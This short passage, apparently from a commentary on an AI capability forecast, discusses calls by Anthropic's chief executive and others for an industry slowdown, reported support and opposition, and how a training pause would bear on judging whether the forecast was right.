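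The forecast applies only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Its authors are calling for one because they think companies are not on track to make such a system safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and US President Donald Trump disagreed. If the leading companies paused their largest training runs for six months, a missed date would be little evidence for or against the forecast, but a brief pause at one company shouldn't excuse a miss of a year or more.
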